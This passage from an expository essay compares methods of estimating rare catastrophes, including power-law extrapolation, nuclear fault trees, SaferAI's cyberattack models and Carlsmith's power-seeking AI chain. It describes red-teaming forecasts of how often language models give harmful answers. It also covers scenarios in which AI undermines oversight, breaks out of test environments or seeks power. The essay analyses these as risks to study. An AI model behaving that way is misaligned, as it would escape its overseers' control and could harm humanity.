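If α is 1 or less (ξ of 1 or more), the mean is infinite. For example, if every loss is at least one unit and the chance of losing more than x is 1/√x, then α is 0.5 and half of all losses are below 4. Losses between 10 and 100 are rarer than losses between 1 and 10, but they are so much larger that they add about three times as much to the mean. Each further tenfold band adds about three times as much as the one before it, so the sum grows without limit.

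Actual losses have a ceiling, because there is only so much to lose, so their mean is finite. But it depends almost entirely on where the ceiling is. If every loss above a million counts as a million, the mean in this example is about 2,000. With a ceiling of a billion, it is about 63,000. Nobody can find the ceiling by studying losses of 4 or 40. The average of past losses is also a poor guide, since it is usually far below the true mean until one huge loss raises it. The average cost of a nuclear accident has this weakness, because a handful of events account for most of the recorded cost.

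Fitting a power law takes care, because several other curves also look straight on a log-log plot over a short range of sizes. A line fitted to small events spanning two orders of magnitude is weak evidence about events four orders of magnitude larger.

### Floods and asteroids

Governments rely on such extrapolations. After a storm surge killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, Dutch planners set a standard for new sea defences. Those on the most densely populated stretch of coast had to withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years, although reliable records covered a century at most.

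In the table above, going from the hundred-year level to the 10,000-year level multiplies the height above the threshold by 1.4, 2 or 5, depending on the shape. The Dutch could tolerate this uncertainty partly because they could check the curve against other knowledge. A surge depends on the strength and duration of the wind and on the depth and outline of the North Sea, so an engineer can ask what storm would produce a given level and whether such a storm is physically possible. The engineers also needed only a height to build to, and a dike built to that height stops nearly every flood even if its estimated return period is somewhat wrong.

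*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, uses asteroid impacts as its example of a catastrophe whose probability people can estimate in advance.

 

According to the essay, records of thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls as energy rises, and this curve can be extended to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Physics supports the extension, because rocks of every size obey the same laws of motion. An asteroid ten times as wide has about a thousand times the mass and, at the same speed, a thousand times the energy. Astronomers don't depend on the curve alone, since they can also count large asteroids that have never hit anything and calculate from their orbits whether they will hit the Earth.

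However, small impacts only help scientists estimate how often large ones occur. A small impact breaks windows, but a very large one could fill the atmosphere with dust and ruin harvests worldwide, so scientists have to use physics to work out separately how much energy it takes to cause a global catastrophe.

### Rare behaviour in language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from tests that found no harmful answers by measuring how close each query came to causing one, not just whether it did. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse the same query many times and then give a harmful answer. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behaviour in question.

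These probabilities are often small but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

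Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The method plots the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of how rare each one is, then fits a straight line. Extending the line estimates the score of the worst query in a much larger set. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸), and the worst in a thousand has one of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then elicit a harmful answer once in 100 tries, the worst in 100,000 once in 10, and the worst in a million once in about 3. A test of a thousand queries could therefore produce no harmful answers even though some queries would routinely produce them after release.

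Using a straight line here means assuming a shape of 0, the middle row of the table. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this, including an analogy with how regularly models improve with more training, but it remains an assumption that they check by experiment.

In the main experiment, they tested four Anthropic models for misuse. They forecast from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the results with sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The straight-line forecast of the highest elicitation probability in the larger set was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecast came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000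 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a miss that large could be small in absolute terms.

The direction of the errors matters for safety, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The straight line underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. It also forecast the share of queries that would pass a given danger level more accurately, with an average error of about a factor of six, compared with several thousand for the bell curve.

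Most of these results use the probability that the model produces one particular text as a stand-in for harm. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, Jones and colleagues were right 75% of the time when they predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption fails, and note that attackers may adapt to a model. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset, measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

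They trace the errors to several causes. The usual way of plotting the highest scores tends to make forecasts too high, which may help explain why underestimates were the minority in the earlier study. A tail heavier than exponential makes forecasts too low, and so can a rare kind of input. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. The fitted line then describes only the common prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can fix this if a model's behavior on common prompts is a poor guide to its behavior on rare ones.

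To fix this, they retrain the model so that its worst scores fall near the line. In an artificial game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training gave about a threefold improvement. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

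Angell and colleagues report more encouraging results. They estimated the elicitation probabilities of 30% of a set of 7,725 queries and used them to reliably predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. But the set consisted of 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, so a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both parts. The experiment therefore tested predictions for new wordings more than for new kinds of request. New wordings still matter, since rephrasing a request without any attempt at trickery could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude.

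Another approach is to search for extreme responses directly instead of extrapolating to them from ordinary ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, generate variations on them and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They applied this to runaway and repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The probabilities varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues caution that these are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

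For more common behaviour, a developer can avoid extrapolating from small events to large ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations using a new model and counting the bad responses. The resulting estimates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. But the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, such behaviour could still occur up to 5,000 times daily.

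### When a large event has a different cause

Small events are a guide to large ones when the same process produces both. Suppose a town downstream of a dam has a century of flood records, all from rain. Floods occur about once a year, and their heights above a fixed threshold follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 unit. From these records, the town would expect a flood 20 units above the threshold about once in 485 million years. But if the dam fails once in 2,000 years and each failure sends down a wave of that height, the true frequency is more than 200,000 times greater. There is a 95% chance that a century of records contains no dam failure, and another century of only rain floods would make the town more confident in its incorrect estimate.

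Some large AI harms, like heavy rainfall, may arise in the same way as smaller ones. A very large AI-enabled fraud, for example, may work much like a small one, but with more victims or richer ones. With good data on losses, an analyst could fit a distribution to them and use its tail to estimate how often very large losses would occur. However, models and defences change so quickly that the assumption of stable conditions would be doubtful within a year or two.

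Loss of control looks more like the dam. It would require an AI system to undermine oversight and keep doing so while people tried to stop it, and a billion mildly harmful chatbot answers contain no example of that. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues more broadly that the asteroid method does not carry over to other existential risks, because it works only for purely physical systems. This seems too strict as a general rule, since insurers use past liability claims to estimate the chance of very large ones, and those claims depend on juries and lawyers. The essay's conclusion still holds for loss of control, because no set of smaller events is known to come from the same process.

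An AI model's breakout from a test environment might be such a smaller event, or it might be an ordinary software fault that could never lead to anything worse. To tell which, an investigator has to know what further steps lie between the breakout and a catastrophe, and how likely each is to fail.

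## Building an accident's probability from its parts

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the probability of an accident by splitting it into steps, such as component failures, and combining their probabilities. Nuclear engineers have used this method since the 1970s. They could not wait for enough reactor meltdowns to estimate their frequency directly, but pumps, valves and diesel generators fail often enough to have known failure rates.

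### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and runs forward in time. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply on average once every ten years. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so a backup system has to cool it. The tree branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. Each path ends in either a safe state or damage to the reactor core.

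A fault tree runs backwards, from one failure to its possible causes, and supplies the probability for a branch. Say the backup cooling can fail because its pump doesn't start (5 in 10,000), because the pump has no electricity (3 in 10,000) or because a worker left a valve closed (2 in 10,000). Any of these is enough, so the tree joins them with an "OR" gate. For small probabilities one can simply add them:

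0.0005 + 0.0003 + 0.0002 = 0.001

If the reactor has a second cooling system, and either can do the job alone, the core is in danger only when both fail. This is an "AND" gate, which multiplies:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

On these figures, one loss of power in a million damages the core, or one every ten million years. Real trees are much larger. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, kept their model of a common reactor type simple, but it still has 77 fault trees and more than two million combinations of failures.

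### Failures that share a cause

The multiplication is correct only if the two systems fail independently. But both pumps may have the same design flaw, or the same mechanic may have serviced them badly. Suppose that 5% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is then

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in a million. Nearly all of this comes from the shared causes, so adding a third identical system would hardly help. If failures were independent, a third system would make the risk a thousand times smaller.

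Ayoub and colleagues use a range of 2% to 20% for the shared portion. In this example, the chance of losing both systems is then between about 1 in 48,000 and 1 in 5,000. The result depends mainly on the shared portion, which engineers know only to within a factor of ten.

Sometimes the event that starts an accident also disables the protection against it. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that standard estimates of core damage are too low for this reason. The usual calculation multiplies the rate of triggering events by the fraction of time that the protection is out of order. With a trigger every ten years and protection that is out of order 0.1% of the time, the calculation gives core damage once in 10,000 years. If one trigger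 in a hundred also disables the protection, the true figure is about once in 900 years. Ignoring this effect can only make the estimate too low, because a triggering event can disable the protection but cannot repair it.

Wortman and colleagues' conclusion that regulators shouldn't use the estimates at all seems too strong. An analyst who has thought of a tsunami can give it its own tree, in which the wave and the loss of the generators happen together. But the bias remains for any connection nobody thought of, and there is rarely enough data to estimate the others accurately.

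### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault and event trees on a complex engineered system. A team under the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen analysed two American plants and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team then scaled its results to 100 reactors, and the summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites.

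A review group appointed by the commission reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated how uncertain they were. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. The study had correctly identified the main sources of risk, even if its probabilities were doubtful.

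### Predictions against the accident record

Enough accidents have since occurred for a rough test of the probabilities. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, report that assessments of light-water reactors, the most common type, typically predict core damage once in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. The world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, in which even the highest predicted rate implies only about one such event. There had been three to five: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima, which counts as one or three because three reactors melted.

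Only the lower predictions are hard to reconcile with this record. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more independent accidents in 12,500 reactor-years would be about 13%. If it were 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about 1 in 3,400.

Large releases of radioactivity are predicted to be about a tenth as frequent as core damage. If they occurred once per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 140. There have been two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but Chernobyl's reactor was of a different kind from those the predictions cover. Excluding Chernobyl leaves one large release, and the chance of at least one is roughly 1 in 10. Sornette and colleagues warn that broad conclusions from such small numbers are unreliable, and here the result depends largely on whether one accident is counted.

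More data came from a database of 99 nuclear events from 1952 to 2009 that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. The predicted curve, which dates from the 1970s, falls off quickly beyond a billion dollars, but the recorded losses follow a power law, whose tail falls much more slowly. Events costing more than a billion dollars were about a hundred times as frequent as predicted.

The hundredfold gap is a rough figure. The database draws partly on newspaper reports and covers several kinds of nuclear facility, while the predictions are for power reactors. Sornette and colleagues say that it isn't reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

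They also show how a small error at each step could produce such a gap. In their simplified model, an accident moves through successive levels of damage and may stop at any of them. The model fits the predicted losses if the chance of going on to the next level is 90%, and the recorded losses if it is 95%. At 90%, about 1 accident in 38,000 gets through a hundred levels. At 95%, about 1 in 170 does. (The recorded losses also require the damage to grow faster from one level to the next, by 10% instead of 5%.)

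Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, repeated the exercise with 174 accidents. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the total damage. They found that accidents had become less frequent since the 1970s, and that after Three Mile Island the median loss fell by a factor of about 3.5 but the tail became heavier. These changes in losses conflict with the results of Sornette and colleagues, who saw no significant change in the distribution of losses over time. Wheatley and colleagues also found signs that the largest events are too large even for the heavy tail that fits the others. They call these outliers "dragon kings" and associate them with accidents that run out of control. If they are right, even a power law fitted to the smaller accidents would underestimate the worst ones.

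The years since then have added little evidence. Wheatley and colleagues gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years, and none happened, which is weak evidence against their forecast. In the decade after Fukushima, the world's reactors ran for roughly another 4,000 reactor-years without core damage. If the rate were still three accidents in 12,500 reactor-years, the chance of no accidents over that period would be about 38%.

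Specialists in these assessments object that the comparison is unfair. Wheatley and colleagues report their argument that many studies cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant, so the results should not be expected to match a record that includes tsunamis. Sornette and colleagues add that specialists have long regarded the figures as a way to find weaknesses and decide where to spend safety money, not as the true risk.

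This is a good defence of the method as engineers use it. Three Mile Island supports it, and a ranking of weaknesses can still be right when every probability in it is ten times too low. But a hazard the analysts left out, such as a tsunami, is missing from the ranking too. Politicians and insurers also sometimes use the figures as estimates of the total risk, which they are not, even according to this defence.

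### Learning from near misses

Precursors, events that go part of the way to an accident, are much more common than accidents. To analyse one, engineers take the plant's tree, assign a probability of 1 to whatever happened, and recalculate. The result is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage.

Ayoub and colleagues work through two cases. In one, a reactor loses outside power while one of its two diesel generators is out of service. The probability of core damage is then about 0.0013, or 1 in 770. In the other, one of three pumps in a backup cooling system is broken for a month. This raises the core-damage rate from 3.9 to 7.4 per 100,000 years, but only for that month, so it adds about 3 in a million to the probability of core damage. By this measure, the first event is about 450 times as serious.

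If one pump has failed because of a flaw that the other may also have, the analyst should no longer use 1 in 1,000 as the other's chance of failing. With the 5% share from the earlier example, that chance is now at least 1 in 20.

Precursors can also provide an estimate of the accident rate for a whole fleet. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce forty events like the loss of power above. The expected number of core-damage accidents is 40 × 0.0013 = 0.052, or about one per 19,000 reactor-years. This estimate uses far more data than a count of meltdowns, but the probabilities of the steps that didn't happen still come from the tree.

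Near misses also correct the rates that go into the tree, with the largest corrections for the rarest events. In the model that Ayoub and colleagues use, the evidence on power losses is equivalent to 54.5 losses in 1,750 reactor-years, so one more loss would raise the estimated rate by about 2%. For the rupture of a large coolant pipe in one type of reactor, the evidence is equivalent to 0.3 ruptures in 50,800 reactor-years, so one actual rupture would more than quadruple the estimate.

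None of this works without a tree that has reasonable numbers in it, and people have only recently begun to build such trees for harms from AI.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt so far. It models nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a state spying on another government. The team favoured attacks that had been common and that AI seemed likely to affect.

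Each model estimates the yearly damage worldwide as a product of four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, 100 groups that each try 20 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success would together cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by only 50%, the total would be about five times as high.

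The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the probabilities of its steps. The team took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do, such as getting into a network, moving around in it and copying data out. An attack succeeds only if every step does, and each step's probability assumes that the previous one succeeded.

The team first used police and industry data, past cases and expert review to estimate all these numbers for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. It then estimated how much AI would change them. Nobody has measured this directly, so the team used AI systems' scores on two sets of test problems as a substitute. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Experts looked at a task and estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up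 to that difficulty.

Building a probability from its parts takes a lot of work. For one model, each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part, giving estimates before and after a group discussion. The experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the others, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

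The team combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the combined estimate is. Taking all the values in a round from one expert preserves any general optimism or pessimism that expert has, which would partly average out if the computer mixed experts.

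In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. An AI system that could solve every task in both sets would raise it further. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario.

The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also describe a statistical cause. The estimates without AI had long upper tails, which raise the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average fell even where they thought AI made little difference. At least part of the apparent decrease therefore comes from how the simulated experts express uncertainty.

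The ransomware scenario with human estimates allows one check on the simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the humans', and the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times theirs. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The humans also made some odd choices. One put a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value.

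The models assume that defenders don't adapt and that attackers get past all of an AI system's safeguards, which makes the risk look too high. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and rely on experts to allow for rare, enormous losses, which makes it look too low. There is no reason to expect the errors from these simplifications to cancel out.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see precisely where they disagree, and they think the models can already help set priorities. Engineers defend reactor studies in a similar way, though they at least have failure rates based on actual counts for most reactor components.

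### Checking the models and finding what they leave out

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the open problems in this kind of modeling. Some of them had also worked on SaferAI's models. The hardest problem is validation. Nobody can show that a model is accurate without comparing it with real outcomes, but the purpose of these models is to avoid waiting for those outcomes. Reactor studies faced the same problem until the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

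For now, analysts can test parts of a model. In some experiments, novices attempt a hacking task with or without an AI system, and analysts can compare the difference in results with the model's assumption for that step. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones change the model's estimate. This shows where better data would help most, but a model can pass such a test and still be wrong.

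Cybercrime happens often enough that a model's predictions can be checked more directly. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses don't visibly change, its builders know to review it. But estimates of those losses vary widely between sources. As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to tell what the damage would have been without it.

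The other major problem is missing scenarios. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the total risk, because they add up only the scenarios that somebody listed. A lower bound can help to compare safety measures, but showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound. The lower bound also holds only if the estimates for the listed scenarios aren't too high.

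*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes lengthening the list by having one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. The idea comes from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Repeating the process would add events that nobody had imagined before. This should improve the estimates, but nobody could tell from the finished list how much was still missing.

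Jackson and colleagues also criticise most current models for assuming that their inputs are independent. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that may be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. For AI, many of these pairs probably are related, since a system that is good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at hiding it too. SaferAI's models account for some of these relationships by tying the steps to the same test scores, but nobody has the data to estimate every relationship separately.

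### A chain of premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known estimate of this kind for loss of control comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It is built from six premises about the period up to 2070, rather than from components that can be counted. The probability of each premise assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
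|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have powerful skills, make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
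| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Some critics think that long chains like this make the risk look too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than they seemed at the start,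 so their chance of surviving the sixth should be well above 50%.

Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, so the dispute is over whether he adjusted them enough. For instance, if AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, that would suggest that people were bad at controlling them, and one could argue for a probability above 40% for the next premise.

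A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. People could use AI to seize power, or a company could lose control of a system it had never released. If other routes had a combined probability of 5% and were independent of Carlsmith's, the total would be almost 10%. Carlsmith's figure is only for power-seeking by AI systems that people have put into use, so it is wrong to quote it as the probability of any catastrophe from AI.

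The same arithmetic can produce a high risk. Nate Soares, who also works on AI risk, has argued that many things have to go right for humanity to come through safely. If there were six, each with an 80% chance, the chance of a good outcome would be only 26%. The result can therefore depend on which outcome people split into steps, especially when they are reluctant to give any step a probability near 0 or 1.

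The other main objection is that the six numbers are guesses. An engineer can look up how often pumps fail, but nobody has a record of how often advanced AI systems seek power. Lowering the probability of each of the first five premises by ten percentage points reduces the result to about 2%, and raising each by ten increases it to 12%. Reviewers of the report gave estimates that varied far more, from well under 1% to over 75%.

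Splitting a question into steps can still improve a guess if the errors are independent, because some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. It helps much less if all six answers reflect one general attitude, such as how far someone trusts AI developers to fix problems in time. The answers will then tend to be all too high or all too low, and multiplying them compounds the error.

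Readers can use the chain to update the estimate. Someone who thinks AI progress since 2021 has shown the first two premises to be true can replace both probabilities with 1. The remaining four then multiply to about 10%, twice the original figure, even if that reader hasn't changed their mind about how hard AI systems are to control.

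## Predicting harm from theory and simulation

The probabilities in Carlsmith's chain are guesses because nobody has a theory from which to calculate them. Physicists and chemists sometimes have such a theory and can use it to predict events that nobody has seen. Engineers can send a spacecraft along a new route because astronomers have tested the law of gravity on planets and moons for centuries and ground stations can measure the craft's position and speed.

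Most large harms involve several processes, so scientists combine theories of each process in a simulation. They can often check the parts against real events, even though they can't check the final output against a disaster that hasn't happened. For example, in a simulation of smoke from burning cities, they might test the fire component against data from forest fires and the dimmed-sunlight component against data from volcanic eruptions. The transfer assumption is that each part still works at the scale of the disaster and that no important part is missing.

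*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) distinguishes a theory from the models people build with it. Someone predicting an asteroid's path can rely on Newton's theory of gravity, but still has to decide whether to include the other planets in the model. Ord and his co-authors also ask whether a theory or model is adequate for the question, rather than whether it is strictly correct. Newton's theory is adequate for predicting an asteroid's path but useless for describing electrons in an atom.

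### Two calculations about nuclear bombs

In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and start a reaction that would consume the atmosphere. Colleagues worked through early versions of the argument before the first bomb test, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set it out in full in a report dated 1946. Such a reaction can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. Nobody knew exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists assumed a rate they thought was far too high. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could produce in a large enough volume of air.

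The prediction held, even for later bombs thousands of times more powerful. The calculation gave no probability of catastrophe, though people have quoted one. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower (Kent 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). Kent finds nothing in the analysis that could have produced such a number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested in 2000 that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. Konopinski and his colleagues did mention a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work.

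American physicists underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, which fuses easily. The designers treated lithium-7, which made up about 60% of the lithium, as almost inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, and the extra tritium made the explosion much larger. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men on board, one of whom died within months.

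Nuclear theory was adequate for both the Bravo test and the atmosphere calculation. The Bravo model left out a reaction that the theory allowed and that a laboratory could have measured. The atmosphere calculation was also easier to get right, because the physicists only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and could make pessimistic assumptions about what they didn't know. The designers of Bravo had to estimate the yield itself, and leaving out a source of energy could only make that estimate too low.

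### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The two reactions leave the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. Chemists could measure both reactions in the laboratory, and within a few years instruments on balloons had found CFCs and chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere, as the theory predicted.

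The size of the effect was much less certain. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if emissions continued. Its central figure was about 7% in 1976 and over 16% in 1979, then fell to between 5% and 9% by 1982 and between 2% and 4% by 1984. Much of the change came from new measurements of reaction rates.

In 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay in October had fallen by roughly 40% since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this. The models covered reactions between gases, but in the Antarctic winter thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and another reaction takes place on the surfaces of their particles:

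HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. The reaction between them produces chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into atoms when spring arrives. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986. The next year, research aircraft found very high levels of chlorine monoxide in the same air where ozone was disappearing.

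Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs destroy ozone, but the models were badly wrong about where and how fast. The official estimate of global ozone loss was at its lowest in 1984, when the ozone hole had already formed, though a global estimate is not directly comparable with the loss in a regional hole. The models lacked a reaction, and more precise rates for the known reactions could not have revealed it.

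### Nuclear winter

In a 1983 paper, five scientists, including Carl Sagan, predicted that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to cool much of the Earth for months. Their 1990 update, *Climate and Smoke*, estimated that land beneath the smoke would cool by an average of up to 10–20°C, and by up to 20–40°C in continental interiors.

Nobody can test this directly. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, explain that researchers split the problem into a sequence: the attack, the fires and their fuel, the smoke, its rise, and its spread around the world. For the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere, the sequence is roughly a product:

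soot = area burned × fuel per area × share that burns × soot per tonne of fuel × share that reaches the stratosphere

If researchers know each of the five factors to within a factor of two and the errors are independent, they know the product to within a factor of about five. If all the errors run in the same direction, the product can be wrong by a factor of 32.

The last factor matters a great deal because rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. Soot can also lift itself by absorbing sunlight and warming the surrounding air, which then rises. The 1991 Gulf War provided an unplanned test of this self-lofting. Iraq had threatened to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, and that January the Los Angeles Times article *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991) predicted that the smoke might cover 20% to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere.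 It warned of spring and summer frosts that could destroy Asia's rice crop and threaten the food supply of hundreds of millions of people.

Other researchers disagreed. According to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, the British Meteorological Office and a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected little effect on global temperatures, though possibly strong cooling nearby. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. *Consequences of Kuwait's Fires*, from the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute, reports that after six months a conference of specialists found no perceptible change in the climate. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who had flown through the smoke, found that it contained fewer particles and was less black than expected. It did not rise high and soon left the atmosphere.

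The alarming forecast about the Kuwait oil fires was wrong, but those fires were scattered. A burning city could produce a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air carries smoke much higher. The Kuwait fires tested whether soot released near the ground would lift itself far enough to escape the rain, and in that case it did not.

Later evidence from forest fires was more favourable to research on nuclear winter. In 2017, thunderclouds above fires in western Canada carried smoke up to about 12 kilometres, and over the next two months it rose to about 23. Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* quotes the climate scientist Alan Robock as saying that this natural experiment "validates" the earlier research. His group had reproduced the rise with the same climate model it uses for nuclear war.

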